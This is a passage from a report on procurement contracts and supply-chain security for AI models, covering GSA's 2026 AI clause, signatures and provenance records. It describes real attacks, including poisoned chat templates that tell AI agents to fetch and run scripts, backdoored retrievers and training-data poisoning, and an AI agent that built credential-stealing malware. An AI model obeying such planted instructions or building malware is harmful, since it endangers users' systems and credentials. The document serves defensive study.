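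A retirement notice covers the withdrawal of a named model, but not changes to a model that keeps its name. The table shows what the three kinds of clause would usually give a customer, though a particular contract may go further.

| Event at the provider | Data-breach clause | Uptime credit | Retirement notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies customers' stored prompts | Notice due | Nothing | Nothing |
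| The service fails for four hours | Nothing, unless customers lose data | Credit due | Nothing |
| The provider withdraws a named model | Nothing | Nothing | Notice due |
| An intruder alters the weights or the chat template | Nothing, unless the intruder also reaches customers' data | Nothing | Nothing |
| The provider switches to a more heavily quantised copy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A thief copies the key with which the provider signs its models | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

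The ordinary clauses cover none of the events in the last three rows, which matter most for a model's integrity. The history of these contracts explains much of the gap. Mondaq's *AI Addendums* recalls that online software contracts grew up around products that behaved the same way every time, to which customers brought their data. The risks were losing the data or the service, so nobody needed a clause about the software quietly giving different answers. *AI Addendums* describes many contracts from three or four years ago as already obsolete.

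### GSA's first draft

GSA tried to fill this gap with a standard clause for its acquisition rules, GSAR 552.239-7001, and published a first draft on 6 March 2026. According to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), that draft did not refer to vendors' standard commercial terms, and GSA extended the comment deadline from 20 March to 3 April after industry requests.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applied to any contract for AI capabilities and overrode any conflicting commercial agreement. It made the contractor responsible for every company that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses" the AI, whether or not that company was a subcontractor. It also banned foreign AI systems and components, and it did not let the AI refuse a request because of the vendor's usage policies.

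Its incident terms required the contractor or the company behind it to report any confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovery, and to send daily updates until they had resolved it. The report had to cover the incident's nature and scope, the data it might affect, the immediate remedies, a timeline for full resolution, and steps to prevent a repeat. The contractor also had to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after an incident involving government data.

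The draft had separate terms for changes to the model. Before replacing a model, the contractor had to make a reasonable effort to let the government use the old and new ones side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. It had to report within seven days any change that it identified as materially increasing bias, weakening safeguards or making the model's answers worse. The government could also run its own automated tests on the live system at any time, and the contractor had to supply the tools.

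Despite this detail, the draft included no request for a model's digest, a signature or a provenance record. The five items in the incident report concern data and remedies, so a contractor could complete them all without stating which version of the model was affected or when the altered model was in use. The engineering firm in the pump example would need to know both.

### What GSA gave up, and what it kept

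GSA published a revised draft of the clause on 17 June and held a public listening session on 14 July. It issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two drafts, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares the June draft with the final clause.

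| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts it applies to | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Companies behind the contractor | The contractor answers for all of them | Four defined roles, each with its own set of duties | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
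| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Any incident affecting any company that handles government data | Incidents affecting an LLM used for the contract that may affect government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must use US-run LLMs as much as possible | Contractors must use US-run LLMs as much as possible |
| Contractor's liability for the cost of shutting the system down | No cap | Capped, and only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

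The June draft was more precise than the first, but not always less demanding. Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that the contractor would have needed an attestation from the model's developer, operator, integrator and service provider that each had met the requirements. Here, an attestation is a company's written assurance about its own conduct, which nobody can check against a file. The June draft also stated that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. That exemption is reasonable, and it would still allow them to disclose a digest, which reveals nothing about the weights' values.

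The final clause drops the definitions of the four roles and the duties attached to each. It also replaces the disputed rules on ideological bias with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Contractors authorised under FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets the security of cloud services, can meet the clause's notification duty with reports they already file, if these contain substantially the same information and reach the contracting officer at the same time. This resolves a fair complaint about duplicate reporting, and the buyer loses nothing.

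The main duties survived two rounds of objections. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists the deadlines in the final clause:

| What happens | Deadline for telling the government |
|---|---|
| The contractor plans a material change, such as adding or replacing an LLM | 30 calendar days beforehand |
| A model company decides to withdraw a model | 5 business days after the contractor receives that company's notice |
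| The contractor commits a material violation of the clause | 72 hours after it actually knows |
| A security incident affects government data in an LLM | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

The seven-day rule on changes that make a model worse also remains, and separate rules cover emergency changes. The contractor must still use reasonable efforts to offer the 30-day and 15-day trial periods. But according to Zava, the contractor now has to make only "best efforts" to supply automated testing tools, which the March draft required outright.

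The suppliers therefore won a narrower scope and softer wording, while the government kept its right to early notice and gained a somewhat stronger remedy. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the June draft let the government suspend use of a model until the contractor had fixed its performance, and that the final clause lets the government suspend use at any time.

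Reactions were mostly favourable. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the final version a significant improvement. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but said that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market. The clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, which was one of industry's main complaints.

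GSA could hold out because it is a very large customer. It adopted the clause as a class deviation, a change to its acquisition rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) explains that contracting officers may use such a change at once, must use it in new solicitations from its effective date, and may add it to an existing contract if the contractor receives something in return. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that companies on GSA's standing list of approved suppliers will receive the change through mass modifications. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) warned that these companies would have 60 days to accept a modification and could lose the whole contract if they refused. Few private buyers could threaten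 a leading AI laboratory in this way.

### Whether the clause covers an altered model

The March draft took its definition of an incident from federal information-security law. That definition includes threats to the integrity of an information system as well as to the information in it, so an intruder's edit to a chat template would clearly have counted as an incident.

Under the final clause, the incident must be one that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, which includes the model's outputs. If an edited template slants the outputs, their integrity seems to have suffered. A contractor could reply that nobody tampered with the data, because the system stored each answer exactly as the model produced it. The first reading is better, because "may affect" is broad and the government's interest is in receiving answers from the model it bought. But the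 clause leaves room for the contractor's argument, and a contractor with 72 hours to decide whether to report an embarrassing incident will be tempted to use it.

The clause now more plainly excludes some events. If a thief copies a laboratory's signing key but has not yet used it, no government data is at risk, and the contractor does not have to report the theft yet. Nor does it have to report tampering with a model in a repository if the laboratory catches the change before the model serves a government user. The June draft might have covered such incidents at companies that handle government data. GSA narrowed the trigger after objections to reporting supply-chain events that had no direct effect on that data. The change spares the government many irrelevant reports, but it also removes some of the earliest warnings, because an attack on a model usually starts in the supply chain.

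The seven-day rule might cover an altered model indirectly, since tampering can weaken safeguards or make answers worse. However, the notice has to describe the change and its purpose, which suggests that GSA had the supplier's own deliberate changes in mind. The deadline also runs from when the contractor identifies the harm, so a contractor that quantises a model and never measures the effect does not have to give notice. The rule therefore discourages contractors from measuring the effects of their changes.

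The government's right to run its own tests remedies that weakness. It can test the system as deployed and configured for government users, which is much better than testing a separate demonstration copy. The March draft also let the government keep its test questions secret. The questions would still need to look like ordinary traffic, as Fang and colleagues' questions for resellers do, because a contractor can easily recognise requests that arrive through a special testing interface.

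The clause may not cover every embedding model either. The March draft defined an LLM as a generative model that produces natural-language responses. Under that definition, the final clause, which covers purchases of LLM systems, would not apply to a service that sells only embeddings.

### Notice through a chain of companies

A hosted model often reaches its user through several companies, and a notice can be delayed at each one. For example, if a government contractor had received Anthropic's retirement notice on 30 September and taken all five business days to pass it on, the agency would have learned of this planned change on 7 October, 54 days before the model's retirement. That leaves enough time for a 30-day trial of the successor if access starts by the end of October.

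Deadlines for reporting incidents can add up along a supply chain. If a laboratory, a cloud host and an integrator each have 72 hours to tell the next party after learning of an incident, the agency could wait nine days without anyone missing a deadline. A buyer can shorten this by starting the contractor's deadline when any company in the chain discovers the incident, but then the contractor carries the risk that its supplier will be slow. The Coalition wanted GSA to remove this risk.

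The final clause settles some of this by attaching duties to data. A subcontractor takes on the relevant duties only if it handles government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the system. Bruce Andrews of NVIDIA had argued for this approach over the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This is right as a rule about confidentiality, since a developer that never receives the data cannot leak it.

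The clause protects model integrity poorly because it doesn't require notice from the laboratory that publishes an open-weight model. The laboratory may be the first to learn that someone has poisoned its training data or replaced a file on its download page, but it never receives government data and so owes nobody a notice. The prime contractor remains responsible, but it may learn of the problem from the news. It can protect itself better by verifying the publisher's signature whenever it loads the weights and by watching the publisher's security announcements. Signatures complement contracts here because the contractor has the files but usually has no contract with the laboratory.

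### What lawyers advised in 2026

Lawyers who advise buyers have mostly recommended attaching a separate AI schedule to the main contract. Mondaq's *AI Addendums* suggests one whenever a vendor's AI features touch customer content. It criticises the common wording that a vendor may use AI "to improve services", because a vendor could read "improve" as permission to train new models on the customer's data.

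Torkin Manes' *When Vendors Add AI* (1 December 2026) advises buyers to write their own standard schedule before the vendor offers one. The schedule should name the underlying foundation models and any third-party AI services, and extend the definition of customer data to prompts, outputs and embeddings. It should also require the vendor to keep a current record of which other companies receive the data. These terms would help after an incident, because a customer that does not know which model a product uses cannot tell whether news about that model affects it. But they deal more with data than with the condition of the model.

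Zava, who writes about technology leadership, wants private buyers to copy GSA's structure without assuming that they have its power. Zava judges each promise by whether the buyer can see evidence of it before signing, such as a working connection to the successor model, a completed benchmark run on the live system, or a sample record of the steps an AI agent took. The sample record is particularly useful for integrity. The final clause calls for a summary of recorded steps, including which model the system routed each request to, where the system records this. The summary is still the supplier's own account, but it gives the buyer something specific to compare with its own tests.

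Advice to suppliers has focused on the companies that supply them. National Law Review, writing about the March draft, told suppliers to list every AI system they use for government work and to check each provider's terms for conflicts, particularly over training on customers' data. It also urged them to negotiate before accepting the clause, because the draft let the parties revise some paragraphs by agreement. Legal 500, writing about the final clause, tells contractors to put the duties to share information into their own supplier agreements. It also recommends a procedure for distinguishing violations, incidents, material changes and routine updates, since the clause sets separate deadlines for the first three.

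Under this advice, the agency demands notice from the integrator, and the integrator demands it from the laboratory that runs the model. The laboratory is the most likely to know if someone has altered the model, but an integrator with a small account has little to offer in return for a promise of notice.

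## Which known attacks would signatures or provenance records have stopped?

The value of signatures and provenance records depends on which attacks actually happen. The SLSA specification includes a table of threats for each stage between writing software and running it, with a real example for each. The table also suits models if the training run counts as the build. The version below shortens the stages and adds cases from 2025 and 2026 in the last column.

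| Stage | What goes wrong | SLSA's example | Does SLSA help? | Cases involving models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | The maker intends harm | SpySheriff, an anti-spyware program that was itself malicious | Not directly | Booby-trapped models on Hugging Face |
| Source | Someone slips a change into the code | An intruder added two malicious changes to PHP | Yes | |
| Build | Someone tampers with the build, or builds from the wrong code | An intruder infected SolarWinds' build system | Yes | |
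| Publication | Someone uploads a package that the official process did not make | A thief used leaked credentials to upload a false Codecov file | Yes | The LiteLLM library |
| Distribution | Someone alters the package on the site that serves it | A researcher ran mirrors that could have served malicious packages | Yes | |
| Selection | The user gets a package they did not intend | A malicious package had a name like Browserify's | Only indirectly | A fake OpenAI model; abandoned publisher names |
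| Use | The user runs the package unsafely | Default passwords | No | Flaws in the Diffusers library |

Most of the model cases fall at the producer, selection and use stages, where SLSA helps least. This may partly be because security companies can scan public hubs from outside, while only the laboratory could notice tampering inside its own training cluster, and it might not announce what it found. An intruder broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the distribution row is empty because the company saw no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

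### Impostors and inherited names

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake on Hugging Face under the publisher name Open-OSS, with a description copied almost word for word from the original. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the page had instructions to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that steals passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that fetched the malware had a name suggesting that it checked the files' integrity.

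The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The number of people who ran the script is unknown.

A signature check would have stopped this attack only if OpenAI had signed the genuine model and the user's software had required OpenAI's signature. Without that requirement, the impostor could have supplied its own valid signature and an accurate provenance record showing that Open-OSS built the model. Even a strict check would have come too late if it were built into the software that loads models, because the victims started a script by hand, as the page instructed.

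An attacker can also take over a name that users rely on. Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's name and its own. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), an investigation for the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register a publisher name after its owner had deleted the account. Programs that still requested the old model would then download whatever the new owner uploaded under the same name. If the original publisher had deleted the model, its users would have seen downloads fail before the takeover. If the publisher had moved the model to another account before closing the old one, Hugging Face would have redirected requests to the new address, so nothing would have seemed wrong until someone claimed the old name and the redirection stopped.

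Saraf and Balassiano registered abandoned publisher names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed in their model catalogues. They uploaded models containing code that gave them remote access, and both services ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names available for reuse. They told Google in February 2025, and it now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The researchers demonstrated that the attack works, but did not show that criminals have used it.

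A signature would stop a takeover if the original publisher had signed the model, the user had recorded who signed it, and the signer's identity did not depend on the account name at the hub. If a hub signs for whoever holds the account, the new owner of an abandoned name might be able to produce signatures that pass the user's check. Signing with the publisher's own key or company login avoids this problem.

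Users can protect themselves without the publisher's help by pinning the model, which means specifying the exact version (a commit) to download. An attacker's replacement would have a different commit identifier, so the download would fail. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, along with keeping copies of important models in storage the organisation controls.

### Publishers who meant harm

On 26 November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malware in GGUF files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. Downloads had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November, according to the Hong Kong news report *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026).

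An account called Mir2k hid a Windows program at the end of two model files, in a part that model-loading software does not read. It later changed the chat templates so that the model began each answer with a command that would unpack the program if the user ran it. The other three models came from an account called timdedid. Their templates inserted false instructions when the user typed a common phrase, telling any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

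The "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads. Düzgün acknowledges that fewer people may have been affected, and the number is probably much lower. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives 1,946 downloads for Mir2k's two models, and copies downloaded before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the template that triggered it. Even with the new template, nothing happened unless the user ran the command. The timdedid models could harm only people who had given an agent permission to run commands.

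The scan found five malicious models in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000. This may be an undercount, because the scan looked for poisoned templates and hidden data in model files and would not have found a backdoor in the weights.

Neither a signature nor a provenance record would have ruled out these models. Mir2k could have signed both its original files and the later templates, and every signature would have been valid. An accurate provenance record would have shown that Mir2k made them. A user who had pinned the earlier version would have kept the harmless template, but the hidden program would still have been on their disk.

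Pillar Security (2025) had already made the method public in July 2025, when it demonstrated poisoned templates in GGUF files. It also showed that an attacker could make Hugging Face's website display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, did not treat this as a platform flaw and left users to vet the models they download.

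In another case from November 2026, the publisher was an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises research by JFrog, a software company. A new account uploaded a supposed version of Llama 3.2, Meta's open-weight model, but the files were a program for stealing credentials. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the program for a person nobody has identified. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's access key and database password.

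About five hours later, the same account uploaded another fake model that contained no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had stolen data from a real victim. The fake used Llama's name, so a user looking for Meta's release could have rejected it by requiring Meta's signature. But many people publish fine-tuned versions of Llama, and a user who wanted one of those would have had no particular signature to require.

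A company can keep out all of these publishers by accepting models only from publishers on an approved list. Signatures make the list hard to evade because an outsider cannot pose as an approved publisher. The company still has to decide which publishers to approve.

### A stolen release token

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM containing malware that stole credentials. LiteLLM is a Python library that connects applications to model providers. PyPI, the site that distributes most Python packages, counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in its *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM contains no model, but an application's access to its models can depend on the library, and the attack is a clear example of one that provenance could have exposed.

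Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how the attackers got in. LiteLLM's automated release process included the security scanner Trivy but had not pinned its version, and a compromised copy ran in the same environment that held the project's publishing credentials. The attackers used the stolen credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They never put malicious code in the main branch of its source code.

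Dholakia and Jaff say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible because, at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been only about 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, far fewer than the downloads PyPI counted.

Provenance records would have exposed the false versions, because those versions did not come from LiteLLM's source code through its normal release process. This would have worked only if LiteLLM had published such records for earlier versions, so that users expected one, and if users' installation software had rejected packages without one. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, PyPI's system for this, only after the attack.

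A signature would also have worked only if the attackers couldn't get the signing key. If LiteLLM had kept the key in the same environment as its other secrets, the attackers could have stolen it too and signed the malware. SLSA's Build Level 3 prohibits this arrangement by requiring that build steps have no access to the key. LiteLLM has since begun to separate its tests, security scans and publishing, and it plans to sign its releases.

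A lock file, which lists the exact version and digest of each package, is a simpler measure that would also have worked. Developers who used one would have kept the version they already had, but PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest.

### Flaws in the loading software

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Like the Transformers library, it is supposed to run a model's own Python code only if the user allows it. Researchers at Zafran Security found three flaws, rated 7.5 to 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that let a malicious repository run its code without that permission.

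The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes three ways to exploit the gap:

- One flaw involved a file whose name the check overlooked.
- Another depended on the attacker changing the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two download requests.
- The third covered several variants, one of which avoided the check when the user loaded a copy already on disk.

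Zafran reported the first two on 19 March 2026. On 1 May, Hugging Face released a corrected version that performs the check when the code loads. Zafran published its full analysis on 27 July. The library had more than 8.1 million downloads that month, according to The Hacker News (2026). Neither outlet mentions an attack that used the flaws.

SLSA classifies this as a usage threat, which it does not address. A signature would have helped users who accept models only from trusted publishers, because a stranger's repository would never have reached the faulty code. But the software would have to load the same copy of the files it verified. Diffusers itself made the mistake of checking one download and loading another, which let an attacker exploit the gap between them. Pinning a version would probably have closed that 0.3-second gap, since both requests would have fetched the same files, but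 it would not have helped against a repository that was malicious from the start. Updating the library was the complete fix.

### File formats, scanners and waiting

Safer file formats and malware scanners do not depend on knowing who the publisher is, so they might catch attacks that signatures miss, but their results in these cases have been mixed.

| Case | A safer format for the weights | A scanner |
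|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | No help, because the harm came from a separate script | The fake topped the trending list before its removal; a scanner would have had to flag scripts that fetch and run commands |
| Abandoned names | Could stop code in the weights file from running, but the user would still get the attacker's model | Could find malicious code, but probably not a subtle change in behaviour |
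| Mir2k and timdedid | Safetensors loaders reject extra data at the end of a file, which would have blocked Mir2k's hidden program; the templates would still have worked | Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert; Düzgün's own tool detected the models |
| The AI agent's fake models | Would have blocked two malicious pickle files in the first model, but not its loader code | The second model, with no weights to scan, drew no warning |
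| LiteLLM | Does not apply | Users sent PyPI 13 reports; the attackers had got in through a scanner |
| Diffusers flaws | No help, because the code was outside the weights | Could flag unexpected Python files |

A scanner can also fail when an attacker makes a small change. HiddenLayer found six other repositories, uploaded on 24 April, with almost the same script as the fake Privacy Filter. The two scripts had different digests, so a list of known malicious files would not have connected them. But both fetched their instructions from the same web address, so a scanner checking for that address would have found all the repositories.

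Waiting before using new releases might have prevented more of these attacks than any scanner did. PyPI suggests that developers set their software to ignore packages published in, for example, the last three days. A similar delay would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions, the AI agent's models and the fake Privacy Filter, which Hugging Face had removed by 8 May. For models, the delay would have to apply to every new version as well as the first upload, because Mir2k's templates were harmless for the first few days. Waiting also delays security fixes, and it works only because other people download the files first and report problems.

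### An honest signature on poisoned data

A model can pass every signature and provenance check and still have a backdoor. Suppose an attacker puts up web pages designed to make a model misbehave whenever it sees a certain phrase. Months later, a laboratory unknowingly trains a model on a large collection of web pages that includes some of them, then signs the release and publishes a valid Level 3 provenance record.

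Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many such documents an attacker needs. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more data, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

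This result suggests that larger models are not harder to poison, at least up to 13 billion parameters. They would be if an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a subtler one.

This case does not fit well in SLSA's table, because the laboratory is not malicious and both its code and its build are sound. The closest match is a dependency threat, in which a product inherits a fault from one of its inputs. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, describes how a producer can record whether each dependency passed a malware scan or a check against a list of known malicious packages. These checks help only after someone has identified the bad input, so a dataset with 250 unnoticed poisoned documents would pass both.

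A provenance record does not reveal the backdoor, because it identifies the dataset by a digest, which does not indicate the quality of the contents. People could not realistically find the poison by reading the data, either. The largest model in the study trained on about 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned documents. Tests of the finished model are also likely to miss the backdoor, because it does nothing until someone uses the trigger phrase.

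Pinning the dataset's digest guards against later changes but not poison that was already there. The signature on the original weights would also stay valid in the *Mind the Gap* attack on quantised models.

Once someone discovers the poisoned documents, the laboratory can use its records to find every model trained on that dataset. Some of these models may not have the backdoor, such as one trained on only 100 of the poisoned documents. If a training run used only part of the dataset, the record has to show which part, or the laboratory must treat the model as exposed. If investigators know the trigger phrase, they can test each model for the backdoor. Otherwise, the laboratory has to choose between retraining the models and continuing to use them with closer monitoring.

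### Missing identity checks or unknown publishers?

These cases can support two opposite conclusions about what would protect users best. One is that attackers mostly exploit missing identity checks. The fake Privacy Filter imitated OpenAI's release, Saraf and Balassiano took over other publishers' names, and LiteLLM's attackers uploaded malware as if they were its developers. If publishers signed their work and users' software rejected the wrong signer, all three attempts would have failed.

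The other conclusion is that most victims chose a publisher they knew nothing about. People who downloaded an "uncensored" model from Mir2k are very unlikely to have thought it came from a major laboratory. Of the six repositories HiddenLayer linked to the fake Privacy Filter, one was named simply DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but most of the others had names that suggested converted, merged or uncensored models. Such models normally come from third parties, so users have no official signature to look for.

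Download counts cannot settle the question. The fake Privacy Filter had about 100 times as many recorded downloads as the five models in Düzgün's scan, but most of its downloads were probably fake. LiteLLM's count includes downloads by automated systems that may install the same package many times a day. Each conclusion may be right for different users. A company that runs models from a few well-known laboratories would benefit from identity checks, while a hobbyist who tries models from strangers needs protection against the publishers themselves.

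Hugging Face is in the best position to find out which group is larger. Its records could show how many separate people downloaded a malicious model and what they searched for first. If most people who downloaded the fake Privacy Filter had searched for OpenAI's model, an identity check could have protected them. If most had found it on the trending list, a check would have helped only if it also warned them that the publisher was not OpenAI.

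An experiment would give better evidence. When a model closely resembles a release signed by another publisher, Hugging Face could show a warning to a random half of the people who open its page, and compare how many in each half download it. If the warning put most people off, the case for identity checks would be much stronger. If people downloaded the model anyway, Hugging Face would have more reason to improve its scanning and limit what new accounts can publish.

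## What is different about embedding models?

Signatures and provenance records work on embedding models without change, as the support-search example showed for provenance, but they leave two problems unsolved.

One difference is that people don't read an embedding model's output. If someone slants a chat model towards one brand of pump, a customer may notice the brand in the answers. An embedding model returns a vector of perhaps 3,072 numbers, which software compares with other vectors. If an altered model moves the best article from first place to fortieth in the search results, the user sees other articles that look reasonable and has no reason to suspect that a better one exists.

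The other difference is that stored vectors depend on the model that made them. A company that searches ten million passages usually embeds each passage once, keeps the vectors in an index, and then embeds only the queries. The signature on the model's folder does not cover that index. The company can replace a chat model without losing anything it has stored, but if it replaces the embedding model, it normally has to embed every passage again.

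### Why vectors from two versions do not mix

Suppose a model's vectors have only two numbers each. Version 2 has learned the same relationships between texts as version 1, but each of its vectors is rotated a quarter turn from version 1's vector for the same text.

| Text | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Article about refunds | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Article about passwords | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
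| Query: "How do I get my money back?" | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.28, 0.96) |

The search software scores an article by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. With version 1, the refund article scores 0.96 × 1 + 0.28 × 0 = 0.96, and the password article scores 0.28. Version 2 gives the same scores, so each version works well on its own.

If the company starts embedding queries with version 2 but keeps its version 1 index, the refund article scores −0.28 × 1 + 0.96 × 0 = −0.28 and the password article scores 0.96. The search returns the wrong article with a high score. The database raises no error because both versions return two numbers. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) observes that vector databases treat the embedding model as fixed.

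Embedding models are typically trained to place related texts close together and unrelated ones far apart. Rotating all the vectors together does not change the distances between them, so nothing in this training makes two runs arrive at the same orientation. Real models also differ by more than a rotation. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a search that compares vectors from different models would tend to return arbitrary passages with low scores.

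Two embedding models can be incompatible even if their outputs are the same size. Google's two current embedding models both return 3,072 numbers by default, but Google's *Embeddings* guide calls their spaces incompatible and says that customers who upgrade must re-embed all their data.

Some embedding models share a vector space by design. Cohere says customers can index documents with its Embed 5 Pro model and embed queries with the faster Embed 5 Fast. A company can also train a small program to convert new query vectors into the old model's space. Vejendla (2025) tested this in *Drift-Adapter* on text collections and a million-item image set, and recovered 95% to 99% of the search quality of full re-embedding. *When the Bill Falls* argues that reusing the old index only defers re-embedding. The converter is a new artefact that can change search results, so the company should sign it and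 record its version.

The same weights can produce different vectors depending on how the customer uses the model. Google recommends adding a short task description to each text, in one format for queries and another for documents. Customers who shorten the older model's vectors must also rescale them to length 1, but the newer model does this automatically. These settings are in the customer's own code, so the publisher's signature does not cover them.

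### Backdoored retrievers

A retriever is a model that finds documents for a query, and many retrievers are embedding models. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) studied a scenario in which a victim downloads a retriever with a hidden backdoor and uses it to index a clean collection of documents. An AI agent then searches the collection, often several times per question, and writes an answer.

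They fine-tuned two public retrievers, E5 and Contriever, on 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones (9.1% of the total). The poisoned examples taught the retriever to return irrelevant passages when a question contained a trigger ("author", "how" or "##"). The share of poisoned data is high, but here the attacker trains the model and does not need to slip anything into someone else's dataset.

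The table gives F1 scores, which measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct answer, on 1,000 questions from each of two test sets. The trigger was "author".

| Test set and retriever | Original model | Backdoored model, ordinary questions | Backdoored model, trigger added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 55.5 | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 51.0 | 51.1 | 26.6 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
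| TriviaQA, Contriever | 70.3 | 70.0 | 46.8 |

Across all three triggers, the backdoor changed the score on ordinary questions by at most 1.92 points, so the model would pass a normal quality test. When a question contained a trigger, the score fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points. The attacker does not have to insert the trigger. On 90 unaltered questions that already contained "author", the score was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers.

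Another version of the attack promoted a single document, a page about Pavia Cathedral that was already in the collection. When the trigger was present, the page appeared in the top three results of every search round for at least 99.8% of questions. It also appeared for about 2% of ordinary questions, whereas the original retrievers never returned it. A company that counts how often each document is retrieved might notice it. A third version made the agent keep searching. At its strongest setting, the number of search rounds rose by 78% to 88% and the answers got worse.

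Xu and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by training the model further on clean data, in some cases after deleting the smallest 30% of its weights. The gap between ordinary and triggered questions remained at about 23 to 30 points, so a company that fine-tunes a public embedding model on its own documents cannot count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. A removal method adapted from image models also failed. Xu and colleagues also tested seven detectors and showed that an attacker who prepares for them can weaken their signals while keeping the backdoor, although several detectors still did better than chance.

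An attacker can also edit a retriever's weights directly. In *DisarmRAG* (2025), the edited layers differed from a clean reference by a mean KL divergence of about 0.00004, where 0 means identical, and the model's benchmark results barely changed. Like Liu and Tsai's targeted edit, this one would probably pass a check that tolerates small differences but fail a comparison of digests. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes a method that needs no training because it alters only the tokenizer and the table that gives each token its starting vector. A signature that left out the tokenizer would miss the change to it.

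These are laboratory results. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) described backdoor research on embedding models as still at an early stage, and none of the attacks on Hugging Face users in the previous section targeted an embedding model. Xu and colleagues also assume a malicious publisher, whom signing would not stop.

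### Poisoned documents

An attacker can also plant documents in the collection the model searches, without changing the model itself. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) calls this corpus poisoning and distinguishes it from backdoor attacks.

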